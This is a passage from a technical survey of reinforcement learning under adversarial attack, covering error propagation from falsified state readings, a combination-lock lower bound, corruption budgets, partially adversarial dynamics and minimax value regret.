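Liu and colleagues are more hopeful about limiting the distance between the displayed state and the true one. They suggest that the proposition may fail if this distance is at most e and the dynamics and rewards are locally Lipschitz, meaning that a small change in the state changes them by at most a constant times as much. They leave this to future work and don't specify the constant or the length of the episode, both of which turn out to matter.

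### How far an error can spread

Suppose states and actions are lists of numbers. Compare two episodes in which the defender follows the same policy from the same starting state and meets the same random events, but only one of them is under attack. Let d_h be the distance between their true states at step h. The argument uses three constants:

- One step under the policy, without an attack, multiplies the distance between two states by at most λ.
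- The policy's action changes by at most K for each unit of change in the displayed state.
- The next state changes by at most M for each unit of change in the action.

A false reading shifts the defender's action by at most K·e and therefore the next state by at most M·K·e. Writing c for M·K gives

d_(h+1) ≤ λ·d_h + c·e.

Both episodes start in the same state, so d_1 = 0 and

d_h ≤ c·e·(1 + λ + λ² + … + λ^(h−2)).

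With λ = 0.9, the sum never exceeds 10, however long the episode lasts. With λ = 1.5, it is about 4,400 at step 20. If c = 1 and e = 0.001, the attack can move the state by at most 0.01 when λ = 0.9, and by as much as 4.4 at step 20 when λ = 1.5.

The constant λ describes the system together with the policy, so a good policy can make an unstable system safe. For example, suppose the next state is the action plus 1.2 times the current state. Without any action, errors grow by 20% per step. If the action is −0.5 times the displayed state, each step multiplies errors by 0.7. An attack then moves the state by at most 0.5·e/(1 − 0.7), or about 1.7·e.

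Experiments on simulated robots show that a small radius alone gives little protection. In Li and colleagues' comparison of training methods, a policy trained by the standard method for Hopper, a one-legged robot, earned a reward of 3,081 without an attack and 79 under the most damaging attack with a radius of 0.075. Either the policy or the robot's motion turned small errors into large ones.

### A small slope instead of sublinear regret

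Distance gives a bound on regret if the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1 and falls by at most 1 for each unit of distance. With 20 steps, c = 1 and e = 0.001, an attack then lowers the defender's total reward per episode by at most 0.11 out of a possible 20 if λ = 0.9, and by at most 6.6 if λ = 1.5.

The benchmark policy gains nothing from the attack either. Together, the attacker's rule and the defender's policy turn the history of true states into an action, possibly at random. That combination is itself a policy for the unattacked MDP, so its expected reward is at most V*, the reward of the best policy without an attack. If the defender plays a policy that earns V* when nobody attacks and loses at most C·e under any attack, it follows that

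Regret(T) ≤ C·e·T.

The defender achieves this without learning anything about its attacker, but the bound still grows linearly in T, with a small slope. In the example with λ = 0.9, C is about 112, so the regret could reach 112 after 1,000 episodes and 112,000 after a million.

The linear growth of C·e·T hardly matters in a short deployment, because C·e·T is no larger than C·√T as long as T is at most 1/e². For e = 0.001, this holds for the first million episodes.

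A policy that chooses between separate actions, such as "left" and "right", usually jumps from one to the other at some point and is not Lipschitz. A different argument covers this case. Let Q_h(s, a) be the expected reward from step h onwards if the defender takes action a in state s and then plays optimally without an attack. Suppose that, for the same action and the same random events, one step multiplies the distance between two states by at most L. Then Q_h changes by at most G_h for each unit of distance, where

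G_h = 1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−h).

A defender that treats the displayed state as true picks the action with the highest Q_h in that state. It may overrate that action by up to G_h·e and underrate the best one by up to the same amount, so it loses at most 2·G_h·e at that step. With 20 steps and e = 0.001, the total loss is at most 0.24 points for L = 0.9 and 0.42 for L = 1. For L = 1.5, the bound exceeds the 20 points available, so it is useless.

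### Policies that barely react to false readings

Zhang and colleagues, who introduced the state-perturbation model, prove a bound that doesn't require smooth dynamics. They consider play without end, in which a reward t steps ahead counts γ^t times as much as an immediate one, for some discount factor γ below 1. Let D be the largest total variation distance between the policy's action probabilities in a true state and in a permitted false one. (Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of actions.) From any starting state, the strongest attack then costs the policy at most

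α·D, where α = 2·[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²]·R

and R is the largest possible reward per step in absolute value.

With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the constant α is about 19,800, while a policy can earn at most 100 in total. The bound is therefore informative only if false readings change the action probabilities by less than about half a percentage point. This condition is so strict because the bound also covers worlds where a single wrong action is disastrous.

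If a policy draws its action from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a false reading shifts the mean by at most K·e, then D is at most K·e/(2σ). The loss is again proportional to the attack radius. Zhang and colleagues add a penalty for such shifts to the training objective, which pushes the policy towards similar behaviour in neighbouring states.

The bound compares a policy's reward under attack with its own reward without one, so it doesn't guarantee low regret by itself. A policy that ignores its readings has D = 0 and loses nothing to the attack, but it may earn little even without an attack. In a three-state example from the same paper, the policy that is optimal without an attack earns zero under attack, while random actions still earn something. The example also shows that there may be no policy that is best from every starting state under the strongest attack, because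 doing better from one can mean doing worse from another.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, prove that this conflict disappears if no permitted false state changes which action is best. The ordinary optimal policy then earns V* in every episode whatever the attacker does, so its regret is zero.

It is less clear how often the condition holds. Li and colleagues argue that exceptions are rare in complex tasks, because they occur only within distance e of a state where two actions tie or the value function jumps. They estimate the volume of these states as roughly e^d in a state space with d dimensions. That seems too optimistic when the best action changes from one region to another, since the border between two regions usually has d − 1 dimensions and the volume near it shrinks roughly in proportion to e. If "left"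 is best in one half of a unit square and "right" in the other, an attack with a radius of 0.01 can change the best action in a strip covering 2% of the square, whereas e² would be 0.01%. Volume also understates the risk if the defender spends much of its time near the border.

If errors do not grow, mistakes near such a border add little regret, because the two actions are almost equally good there. The bound 2·G_h·e covers this case.

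In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) build the condition into the model by allowing only false states that leave the optimal action unchanged. They consider the difference from the original model negligible in complex environments.

Even where the condition holds, it protects the exact optimal policy but not necessarily a trained approximation. The 2024 paper proves that a value function can be very accurate on average while almost every state is within an attacker's reach of a state where the policy errs. For example, on a line of length 1, 50 faulty intervals spaced 0.02 apart, each 0.00001 wide, cover only 0.05% of the states, but an attacker with a radius of 0.01 can reach one from anywhere. To prevent this, training has to control the largest error instead of the average one.

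### Rebuilding the lock from small errors

If errors can grow, an attacker can rebuild the combination lock with arbitrarily small false readings. The following construction is also original to this reference and adapts the earlier example of the operator and the lamps.

An operator passes m stations. At each one, a needle points a small distance e/2 to the left or right of centre, at random, and the operator must press the button on the same side. A fault level g starts at 0. The first wrong press raises it to e/2, and later wrong presses don't change it. After the last station, g doubles at every step until it reaches 1, and the operator cannot stop it. The reward at the final step is 1 − g, and all earlier rewards are 0.

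The attacker chooses a secret set of stations and, in every episode, shows the needle on the wrong side at those stations. It also displays the fault level g as 0 until the operator has passed the last station, after which it can display the true values. The false needle is off by e and the false fault level by at most e/2, so every reading is within the permitted radius if distance is measured as the largest error in any one component.

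The defender knows these rules but not the secret set. As with the lamps, the displayed needle positions are fair coin tosses whatever the secret set is, so the defender learns nothing about the set from them. Once g starts to double, the defender can tell that it has made a mistake, but not where. It has to try up to 2^m combinations and loses 1 point each time it fails.

With e = 0.001, 11 doublings turn a fault of 0.0005 into the maximum of 1. An episode with 20 stations then has 32 steps, and finding the secret takes as many attempts as on the earlier 20-step lock. A sensor a thousand times more precise would hardly help, because the attacker would need only ten more doublings.

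The dynamics are Lipschitz with constant 2, and the rewards with constant 1. (For a needle at any other distance from the centre, let a wrong press raise g to that distance unless g is already higher.) For e = 0.001, there are 26 states regardless of the number of stations, so a longer lock breaks any guarantee of the form p(S, A, H)·T^α with α < 1, as before. Small distances and Lipschitz dynamics are therefore not enough to escape Proposition 4.3.

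The lock doesn't even need growing errors to defeat such a guarantee. If the episode ends right after the last station, a mistake reduces the reward only from 1 to 1 − e/2, but the defender still has to search 2^m combinations. For T up to 2^m, its expected regret is at least

(e/4)·(T − 1).

For any fixed e, this exceeds p(S, A, H)·T^α at T = 2^m once m is large enough. But with e = 0.001 and 20 stations, the lower bound is only about 262 points over the first million episodes, in which the best policy earns about a million.

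Suppose now that errors shrink by 10% at every step. The attacker's lock still works if the needle's distance from the centre shrinks at the same rate, so that a mistake at any station leads to the same final reward. The loss from a failed episode is then multiplied by 0.9^m, but there are still 2^m combinations. For each T, choosing m close to log₂ T gives regret of order e·T^0.85. This rules out a guarantee of p(S, A, H)·√T, but not one of p(S, A, H)·T^0.9.

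| Effect of one step on errors | Most a defender can lose by trusting the display, with 20 steps and e = 0.001 | Guarantees the lock rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Shrink by 10% | 0.24 of 20 points | p(S, A, H)·√T |
| Stay the same | 0.42 of 20 points | p(S, A, H)·T^α for every α < 1 |
| Can double | No useful bound | p(S, A, H)·T^α for every α < 1 |

Expansion is dangerous only if the defender cannot counteract it. An operator who could reduce g after the last station would notice the fault once it exceeded the attack radius and could then repair it.

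The lock's hardness also depends on one wrong press having the same effect on the final reward as twenty. If each wrong press added to g, the final reward would show how many presses had been wrong, and m + 1 episodes would be enough to find the secret, as in the earlier example with a reward at every step. Lipschitz dynamics allow both cases. They make neighbouring states behave similarly, but the defender is searching among combinations, and in the lock, changing one digit of a wrong combination usually doesn't change the reward.

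### Where stability does give sublinear regret

In control problems, learners achieve sublinear regret against adversaries that disturb the system at every step. *Online learning with dynamics* (Bhatia and Sridharan, 2020) gives a general account of when this is possible. In each of T rounds of a single run, the learner picks a policy while the adversary picks a loss and a change to the dynamics. The paper measures performance by policy regret.

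Their upper bound has two main terms. The first measures the size of the policy class and is of order √(T·ln N) for N policies. The second measures stability by comparing, in each round, the learner's actual loss with the loss it would have had if it had played its current policy from the start. The difference is small if the learner changes its policy gradually and the effects of earlier policies on the system fade quickly. The proof shows that a suitable algorithm exists but doesn't provide one.

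A lower bound shows that the stability term can be unavoidable. In the example, the state is simply the learner's previous action, and each change of action costs up to L times the distance moved, with a maximum of 1. The regret is at least of these orders:

| Steepness of the penalty | Regret | For a million rounds |
|---|---|---|
| L below 1 | √T | 1,000 |
| L between 1 and (4T)^(1/3) | √(L·T) | 10,000 if L = 100 |
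| L above (4T)^(1/3) | 2^(1/3)·T^(2/3) | 12,600 |

A larger Lipschitz constant allows a steeper penalty, which slows learning, but regret in this setting remains sublinear even when the constant is very large. Playing in blocks also works because the system has a memory of only one action.

Bhatia and Sridharan also treat non-linear systems in which every permitted policy brings any two states closer together by a fixed fraction at each step. If that fraction is 10%, less than 1% of the effect of an old policy remains after 44 steps. This contraction, together with a smoothness condition on the policies, gives regret of order √(T·log T). The mixing assumption of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues similarly brings probability distributions over states closer together, and it allows the dynamics to change from step to step.

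In principle, this framework could include attacks on observations if the adversary's move in each round were its rule for falsifying the state. But the learner sees that move after each round, and a defender that saw the attacker's rule would know the secret set of stations after one episode. Contraction limits the after-effects of changing policy, but it doesn't give a defender facing a lock the information it lacks about the attack.

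Online control shows how a learner obtains this information from true states. Barakat, Lazarsfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Online Learning in Stabilized Linear Dynamical Games with Adversarial Disturbances*, study several agents that act on one linear system. With a single agent, the system has the same form as the linear systems described earlier, but its matrices A and B are fixed and known to the agent:

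x_(t+1) = A·x_t + B·u_t + w_t.

The adversary chooses the disturbance w_t within a fixed limit. The agent has a controller matrix K that keeps the system stable when there are no disturbances. Specifically, A − B·K can be written as Q·L·Q⁻¹, where L shrinks every vector by at least a fraction γ and the product of the sizes of Q and Q⁻¹ is bounded. The effects of old disturbances therefore fade at a known rate.

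After each step, the agent can calculate the disturbance by subtracting A·x_t + B·u_t from the next state. If A = 0.9, B = 1, the state was 2, the input was −1.5 and the next state is 0.7, the disturbance was 0.7 − 1.8 + 1.5 = 0.4. The agent adds a weighted sum of recent disturbances to its stabilising input and adjusts the weights by gradient descent. Because the state depends linearly on these weights and the costs are convex, the agent can tell from small adjustments which direction is better, which it cannot do in the combination lock.

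The resulting regret is of order √T up to logarithmic factors, which matches the lower bound. With N agents, each agent can treat the others' inputs as part of the disturbance, and its regret is at most of order N²·√T. This bound covers opponents with their own aims, but the benchmark holds their actual inputs fixed.

If false readings put each displayed state off by up to e, the disturbance the agent calculates in the numerical example may be off by up to e + 0.9·e = 1.9·e, and the agent cannot tell this error from a real disturbance. When the system is stable and the costs are Lipschitz, each estimated cost is off by at most an amount proportional to e. The same proof then gives a regret bound of order √T plus a term proportional to e·T, so the bound again grows linearly in T with a small slope.

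Smoothness helps more directly when the learner sees the true state and the dynamics are fixed, even if unknown. Vinod, Israel and Topcu (2022), in *On-the-fly control of unknown nonlinear systems with sublinear regret*, consider emergencies such as landing a damaged aircraft. After each action, the controller sees the next state, the cost and the gradient of the cost with respect to the state and action. Because this gradient is Lipschitz, each observation gives upper and lower bounds on the cost of similar actions in similar states. The gap between these bounds shrinks with the square of the distance to the nearest earlier observation. As data accumulate, the controller's choices get close to the best available action, and its regret is sublinear.

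Those data remain valid because the dynamics never change. The benchmark is also weak, since it is the best action for the next step from the state the controller has actually reached. A lock that gives a reward only after a long correct sequence of actions wouldn't add to this kind of regret until the last step.

| Setting | What the learner observes | Dynamics | Benchmark | Regret bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
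| Bhatia and Sridharan, non-linear control | The adversary's moves, after each round | Known and contracting | Best fixed policy from the start | √(T·log T) |
| Barakat and colleagues, one agent | True states, from which it calculates disturbances | Known, linear and stabilised | Best fixed controller in a given class | √T, up to logarithms |
| Vinod and colleagues | True states, costs and gradients | Unknown but fixed, with smooth costs | Best action for the next step | Sublinear |
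| Defender under small attacks | False states and its own rewards | Known, with errors that do not grow | Best fixed policy against the actual attacks | Proportional to e·T |

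## Limiting how often or how much the dynamics may change

The combination lock needs an adversary that can rearrange the transitions at every step of every episode. Many attackers can't do this, because they can tamper only occasionally, control only one machine, or have to move slowly to avoid notice. Restrictions like these can remove the exponential dependence on H, but each applies to a different kind of attacker.

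### A budget for tampering

The corruption model assumes that the dynamics follow one fixed transition function P except where an adversary has changed them. The corruption budget measures the total change. Writing P_t(h, s, a) for the next-state probabilities in episode t after action a in state s at step h,

C^P = min over P of Σ_t Σ_h max over s, a of ‖P_t(h, s, a) − P(h, s, a)‖₁.

Redirecting a transition completely from one state to another uses 2 units, and the budget can never exceed 2HT. If the adversary reverses the effects of "stay" and "switch" in 100 of 1,000 two-step episodes, C^P is 200. Even a change of 0.001 at each of 20 steps adds up to 20,000 units over a million episodes.

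*Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (2019) introduced an early version of this model for episodic problems. Its regret bound was multiplied by the number of corrupted episodes. Chen, Du and Jamieson (2021), in *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, measured the amount of corruption instead and made it an additive term in the bound. Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, obtained regret of order √T + C for a learner that doesn't know the corruption C in advance.

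In these papers, C includes changes to the rewards. An adversary that sets the rewards freely can therefore make the bound linear in T even if it never changes the dynamics, although regret of order √T is achievable in that case. *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions* (Jin, Rouyer and colleagues, 2023) closes this gap with an algorithm whose regret is of order √T + C^P, however the rewards change.

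### How the learner absorbs corruption

Jin and colleagues study a game in which the adversary knows the learner's algorithm but fixes all the dynamics and rewards in advance. The learner sees only its own path. It maintains an occupancy measure, as it would under fixed dynamics, but needs three changes to cope with corruption.

The first is a wider margin of error. The learner estimates P by counting where each action has led, and it recalculates the estimates whenever the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled. After m visits to a pair, the random error is of order 1/√m. Corruption can shift the average by at most a further C^P/m, because the shifts total at most C^P. The algorithm therefore adds a term proportional to C^P/m to its margin. If C^P is 200, this term, ignoring the constant, is 0.2 after 1,000 visits and 0.002 after 100,000.

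The learner also has to estimate losses it didn't observe. Like EXP3, it divides each observed loss by the probability of observing it. It doesn't know this probability exactly, so it uses u, the highest value within the margin of error. With fixed dynamics, the estimates are slightly too low on average, which does little harm. Corruption can make them far too high. Suppose u is 0.01 for some state and the adversary sends the learner there with probability 0.5 in one episode. The expected estimate is 50 times the actual loss, and the learner may start to avoid a state that the best policy passes through.

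To correct this, the learner would ideally subtract C_t/u from the estimated loss, where C_t is the corruption in episode t, but it knows only the total corruption, C^P. Jin and colleagues therefore divide the possible values of u into ranges, from 1/2 to 1, from 1/4 to 1/2 and so on. For each state, the algorithm subtracts a bonus of 4H/u in the first C^P/(2H) episodes in which u falls within a given range, and nothing after that. An episode can contain at most 2H units of corruption, so over the whole game these bonuses add up to at least as much as the ideal corrections. The learner plans to visit the state with probability at most u, so each bonus adds at most 4H to its regret. That makes at most 2·C^P for each state and range, and only about log T ranges matter.

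The last change is to how the learner updates its occupancy measure. The learner shifts the measure towards lower estimated losses, with a penalty for moving it too far. Jin and colleagues use a log barrier as the penalty, which rises steeply as any probability approaches zero. This limits the effect of extreme loss estimates, which arise where the probabilities are small.

Up to logarithms and a term that doesn't depend on T, the resulting regret is of order

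H·S·√(A·T) + H·S⁴·A·C^P,

where S counts a state separately for each step at which it can occur. The second factor is large. With five steps, ten states and two actions, each unit of corruption adds 100,000 to this expression. The total reward over a million episodes is at most 5 million, so the bound is uninformative once C^P exceeds 50, which corresponds to 25 fully redirected transitions.

The margins and bonuses also require the learner to know C^P. To remove this requirement, Jin and colleagues run several copies of the algorithm, each with a different guess at C^P. A master algorithm picks one copy for each episode and gradually favours those that do well. A copy that is rarely picked gets few observations, and giving them more weight to compensate would also magnify the corruption in them.

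The STABILISE procedure solves this by splitting each copy into about log₂ T instances, one for each range of selection probabilities. Each instance discards some feedback at random so that it learns from a fixed fraction of its episodes. An instance that learns from one episode in 16 is exposed to only about a sixteenth of the corruption, so it can use a correspondingly lower guess. The regret remains of order √T + C^P, up to logarithms and factors polynomial in S, A and H.

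If one policy is clearly best and the rewards come from a nearly fixed distribution, a refined version replaces √T with a term of order log² T. This version still needs C^P as an input.

### Comparing with the clean model or the corrupted one

Earlier work on corruption evaluated policies in the uncorrupted model, whereas Jin and colleagues evaluate them in the corrupted one. Regret can be positive in one model and negative in the other. Suppose "switch" normally earns 1 point and "stay" earns nothing, but the adversary reverses these rewards in 100 of 1,000 episodes. A learner that plays "stay" in only those 100 episodes earns 1,000 points. Always switching would have earned 900, so the learner's regret in the corrupted model is −100. In the uncorrupted model, the same choices would earn 900 points and always switching would earn 1,000, so the regret is 100.

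The uncorrupted model is the natural comparison if tampering distorts only training and the learner will later work in a clean environment. A defender attacked while it works receives the corrupted model's rewards. The two scores differ by at most order C^P + C^L, where C^L measures changes to the rewards. Jin and colleagues point out that their bound therefore implies the earlier bound of Wei and colleagues, but not the other way round.

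When regret is measured on the uncorrupted model, regret proportional to the corruption is unavoidable. *On Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Corruptions and applications to block MDP* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) proves a lower bound of order √(SAT) + CSA, where C is the number of corrupted time steps, and gives an algorithm that matches it apart from a term of order S²A.

The idea works even with ten options and no states. Suppose option 1 earns half a point per episode and the others appear to earn nothing. In the first possible world, they really do earn nothing. In the second, one of them earns a full point, but the adversary replaces the reward with 0 the first 100 times the learner tries it. A learner that tries each of the nine options 100 times loses 450 points in the first world. A learner that gives up on one of them earlier can't rule out the second world, where it would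 lose about 950 points over 2,000 episodes if that option were the good one.

*Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (2024) uses corrupted transitions to give the learner a separate problem of this kind at each step of the episode.

Wu and colleagues also show that if a learner doesn't know C but guarantees regret of order √T + T^α·C^β for every C and T, then α + β/2 must be at least 1. This rules out √T + C, which has α = 0 and β = 1. Jin and colleagues achieve √T + C^P without knowing C^P because their adversary is weaker. It has to decide in advance whether to interfere, and C^P counts a change even if the learner never takes the affected action. The adversary of Wu and colleagues sees each action before deciding, so it can use its whole budget on a single option.

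A comparable lower bound for the corrupted model follows from the combination lock. The adversary runs the lock in n episodes. In all the others, it leaves the dynamics fixed and sets every reward to 0, so these episodes add no regret and reveal nothing about the combination. Each lock episode uses less than 2H units of the budget, so the adversary can afford n = C^P/(2H) of them. If n is at most 2^H and H is not very small, the learner's regret is at least about 0.18·n, or

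0.09·C^P/H.

With H = 20 and a budget of 40,000, the adversary can run the lock in 1,000 episodes. The learner is very unlikely to find one combination among a million in that time, and its expected regret is about 248. Regret must therefore grow linearly with C^P here too, as long as the budget is at most 2H·2^H. For larger budgets, the lock gives a bound of order √(2^H·C^P/H), which grows more slowly. Changes to the rewards don't count towards the budget in either direction, so C^L has no counterpart in this comparison.

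### Attacks on a few fixed steps

A single compromised router can exceed any budget that would keep the bound useful. Suppose 19 steps of a 20-step route are perfectly reliable, and the router handling the remaining step alternates between sending traffic to Left and to Right. The average distance from any fixed reference transition function is then at least 1 per episode. After a million episodes, C^P is at least a million, and the bound of Jin and colleagues exceeds the largest possible regret.

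Schlisselberg and colleagues designed their model of partially adversarial dynamics for such cases. The adversary controls the transitions at Λ fixed steps and may change them completely in every episode. The other transitions follow an unknown but fixed rule, but all rewards may change. The paper's examples include a vulnerable router, a robot that meets a few obstacles and an industrial system with specific steps open to attack.

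Since a policy's ordinary occupancy measure changes with the attack, Schlisselberg and colleagues use a conditioned occupancy measure, which separates the adversary's contribution from everything else. A condition c lists what happened at each attacked step so far: the state, the action and the next state. The measure μ(h, s, a, c) is the probability that the policy follows the course described by c and takes action a in state s at step h, assuming that the attacked transitions lead where c says they do. Let ϱ_t(c) be the probability that they really do so in episode t, which is the product of the adversary's transition probabilities along c. The ordinary occupancy measure in that episode is then

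q_t(h, s, a) = Σ over c of μ(h, s, a, c)·ϱ_t(c).

Only ϱ_t changes from one episode to the next.

For example, suppose a packet starts at the compromised router, and the policy picks port 1 with probability 0.7 and port 2 with probability 0.3. In odd episodes, port 1 leads to Left and port 2 to Right, and in even episodes the adversary swaps them. The next step is the same in every episode, and the packet reaches its destination with probability 0.9 from Left and 0.5 from Right.

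| Condition | Probability of reaching the destination under this condition | ϱ_t in odd episodes | ϱ_t in even episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port 1 leads to Left | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 | 1 | 0 |
| Port 1 leads to Right | 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 | 0 | 1 |
| Port 2 leads to Left | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 | 0 | 1 |
| Port 2 leads to Right | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 | 1 | 0 |

The packet arrives with probability 0.63 + 0.15 = 0.78 in odd episodes and 0.35 + 0.27 = 0.62 in even ones. The second column is the same in both because it depends only on the policy and the reliable step.

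This separation lets the learner treat the attack as part of the losses. Its expected loss is the sum of μ(h, s, a, c) times ϱ_t(c) times the ordinary loss. The last two factors act as a new loss that changes in every episode, while the learner searches a fixed set of measures μ. The problem then becomes one of adversarial losses and fixed dynamics, although with many more quantities to track. The learner can also base its actions on c, which gives it some memory. Schlisselberg and colleagues prove that it needs no other memory, because for every history-dependent policy there is an equally good one that uses only the current state and c.

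### How the cost grows with the number of attacked steps

The number of conditions determines how fast the learner can learn. Scattered attacked steps can each begin and end in any state, but consecutive ones allow fewer combinations because each begins where the previous one ended. The main term of the regret bound is H·√(F·T), up to logarithms, with the following values of F for S = 10 and A = 4.

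| Attacked steps | Benchmark | F | Λ = 1 | Λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | History-dependent | S^(2Λ+1)·A^(Λ+1) | 16,000 | 410 trillion |
| Consecutive | History-dependent | S^(Λ+2)·A^(Λ+1) | 16,000 | 41 billion |
| Consecutive | Markov | S³·A^(Λ+1) | 16,000 | 4.1 million |

For consecutive steps and the history-dependent benchmark, the paper's abstract gives a factor of (SA)^(Λ+1), which is 1,600 for Λ = 1 and about 4 billion for Λ = 5. The calculation in the proof supports only the factor in the table, which is ten times larger here. Both are far smaller than (SA)^H, the factor when every step is adversarial, which is about 10^32 for H = 20.

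The bound also contains a term of order H²·S·√(AT), even if no step is attacked. With H = 20 and one attacked step, this is the larger of the two terms. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the learner needs about 28 million episodes to reduce its average regret to a tenth of the largest possible reward, compared with 17 million when all the dynamics are fixed. Five consecutive attacked steps raise the requirement to about 4 trillion episodes against the history-dependent benchmark and 590 million against the Markov benchmark.

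To compete with Markov policies, the learner chooses a complete plan for the attacked block when it enters the block. Plans that lead to the same actions share an estimate, as before, so the exponential dependence on S disappears. But the algorithm has to track every plan separately, and the example with five attacked steps has 4^50 plans, or about 10^30. Schlisselberg and colleagues leave open whether an efficient algorithm can do as well.

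No algorithm can avoid the exponential dependence on Λ. An adversary that controls Λ consecutive transitions can build a combination lock from them. The lock has A^(Λ+1) combinations, since the learner also has to choose correctly at the step after the last attacked transition. With five attacked transitions and four actions, there are 4,096 combinations.

So far the learner has known which steps the adversary controls. If it knows only the number of these steps, it can run one copy of the algorithm for each possible set of steps and use EXP3 to choose among the copies. It also has to pick every copy now and then, because a copy learns only from episodes it has played. This exploration adds a term of order T^(2/3) to the regret.

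There are 20 copies if one step out of 20 is attacked, and 15,504 if five are. The algorithm gives each copy a probability of at least T^(−1/3), so with 15,504 copies T must be at least 3.7 trillion. Schlisselberg and colleagues suspect that a method could improve on T^(2/3) by identifying which steps are adversarial.

The model also covers some attacks on observations. Suppose a compromised sensor swaps the labels of states at one step, and the defender sees the true state at every other step. The transitions into and out of that step both appear to change, so the swap counts as two consecutive attacked steps. If the sensor shows the same reading for several states, the result doesn't apply directly, because the next state depends on information missing from the defender's reading.

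### Dynamics that change slowly

A limit on the speed of change allows a much stronger benchmark. Ordinary regret compares the learner with one fixed policy, but dynamic regret compares it with the best policy for each episode:

Dynamic regret(T) = Σ_t [max over π of V_t(π) − V_t(π_t)].

In the three-episode example at the beginning, the learner's ordinary regret was 1, but its dynamic regret was 2. Dynamic regret is never smaller than ordinary regret, so any upper bound on dynamic regret is also an upper bound on ordinary regret.

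The variation budget B is the total change in the dynamics and rewards between consecutive episodes. For the dynamics, this is the sum over all t and h of the largest value of ‖P_(t+1)(h, s, a) − P_t(h, s, a)‖₁ across states and actions. This sum can be much larger or much smaller than C^P. The table covers 1,000 episodes in which only one transition changes.

| What happens to the transition | C^P | Variation in the dynamics |
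|---|---|---|
| It leads to a different state in one episode near the middle | 2 | 4 |
| It leads to a different state from episode 501 onwards | 1,000 | 2 |
| Its probability moves gradually from one state to another | About 500 | 2 |
| It alternates between two states | 1,000 | 1,998 |

A learner can handle slow change by forgetting. It divides the T episodes into blocks of w episodes and restarts an ordinary learning algorithm at the beginning of each block. Leaving out factors that depend on S, A and H, learning adds regret of order √w in each of the T/w blocks. Old data in a block may mislead the learner by as much as the dynamics have changed since the block began, which adds at most about w·B over all blocks. The total is

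T/√w + w·B.

The best block length is w = (T/B)^(2/3), which gives dynamic regret of order B^(1/3)·T^(2/3). With a million episodes and B = 1, the learner should restart every 10,000 episodes, and its average regret is of order 0.01 per episode. With B = 1,000, it should restart every 100 episodes, and the average rises to order 0.1.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, prove that no algorithm can improve on these powers of B and T. Their adversary also divides the game into blocks of w episodes and draws a new problem for each. The right choice in each problem is better by only about 1/√w, so the learner needs most of the block to find it and loses about √w per block. Each switch to a new problem adds about 1/√w to the total variation, so a budget of B allows blocks as short as about (T/B)^(2/3). The total loss is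 again of order B^(1/3)·T^(2/3).

Zhou and colleagues work with linear MDPs, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of d known features. Their full lower bound is of order

B^(1/3)·d^(2/3)·H^(1/3)·(HT)^(2/3),

where HT is the total number of steps. Their restarting algorithm comes within a factor of about d^(2/3)·H of this if it knows how much variation each block contains. Otherwise their bound grows like B^(1/4)·(HT)^(3/4), and a further version achieves this rate without even knowing the total variation. For ordinary MDPs, they cite earlier algorithms with the same two rates, as well as one whose regret grows like (ℓ+1)^(1/3)·(HT)^(2/3) if the environment changes abruptly ℓ times.

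None of these rates is exponential in H, but dynamic regret must grow linearly in T if B grows in proportion to T. If a fair coin decides in each episode whether "stay" or "switch" earns the point, the dynamic benchmark earns 1 point per episode, while any learner earns at most half a point in expectation. Ordinary regret can still be of order √T, because a fixed policy does no better than the learner on average.

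### What a defender has to secure

To use the partially adversarial model, a defender must list every step where the dynamics could change. It doesn't have to predict what an attacker will do at those steps, but the guarantee fails if an attacker controls a step that isn't listed. Adding safe steps as a precaution makes F grow quickly. With ten states and four actions, each extra consecutive step multiplies F by 40 against the history-dependent benchmark and by 4 against the Markov benchmark.

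The corruption model requires a cap on total tampering, C^P, wherever it occurs. The model suits a defender that can remove intruders quickly. An intruder who controls all 20 steps of a route for 100 episodes uses at most 4,000 units of the cap, far less than a single compromised router that stays in place for a million episodes. The learner can run the algorithm without knowing C^P, but its guarantee depends on the true value. It can't calculate that value from its own experience, because C^P includes changes to the effects of actions it never took.

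A variation budget instead requires a limit on how much the dynamics can change in total over the deployment. An attacker may change the dynamics permanently, as long as such changes are rare or gradual. To enforce this limit, the defender would need a control that the attacker cannot bypass, such as a delay before new routing rules take effect. Without one, an attacker can switch the dynamics back and forth in every episode, so that the total change grows in proportion to the number of episodes.

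## Competing with the worst-case value instead

A defender that cannot limit its attacker can settle for a weaker benchmark. It can aim for the reward that a good policy would earn against the worst possible attacker, rather than compete with the best policy against the attacks that occurred. The exponential dependence on H then disappears, and the defender doesn't have to see the attacker's actions.

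The setting is again a Markov game with fixed rules. Write V(π, ν) for the learner's expected reward in an episode when it follows π and the opponent follows ν. The minimax value of the game is

V* = max over π of [min over ν of V(π, ν)],

and the regret against this value is

Value regret(T) = T·V* − [V(π_1, ν_1) + … + V(π_T, ν_T)].

Value regret is never larger than ordinary regret. There is always a Markov policy π* that guarantees V*. It earns at least V* in every episode, whatever the opponent plays, so the best fixed policy in hindsight earns at least T·V*.

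The gap between the two measures can be large. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* gives the example of a rock-paper-scissors opponent who plays rock in the first half of the games and paper in the second. If a win counts 1 and a loss −1, the minimax value is 0, and a learner can guarantee it by playing at random. Over 1,000 games, random play has zero expected value regret. Its ordinary regret is 500, because always playing paper would have won the first 500 games and drawn the rest.

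Value regret also avoids the difficulty that led to policy regret. The policy π* would have earned at least V* per episode however the opponent reacted to it, so the comparison is fair even against an opponent that adapts to the learner.

### Why the combination lock does no harm here

In the two-player version of the combination lock, the opponent could make the learner lose every episode, so the minimax value is 0. A learner that never finds the combination still wins about half its episodes, so its value regret is about −T/2.

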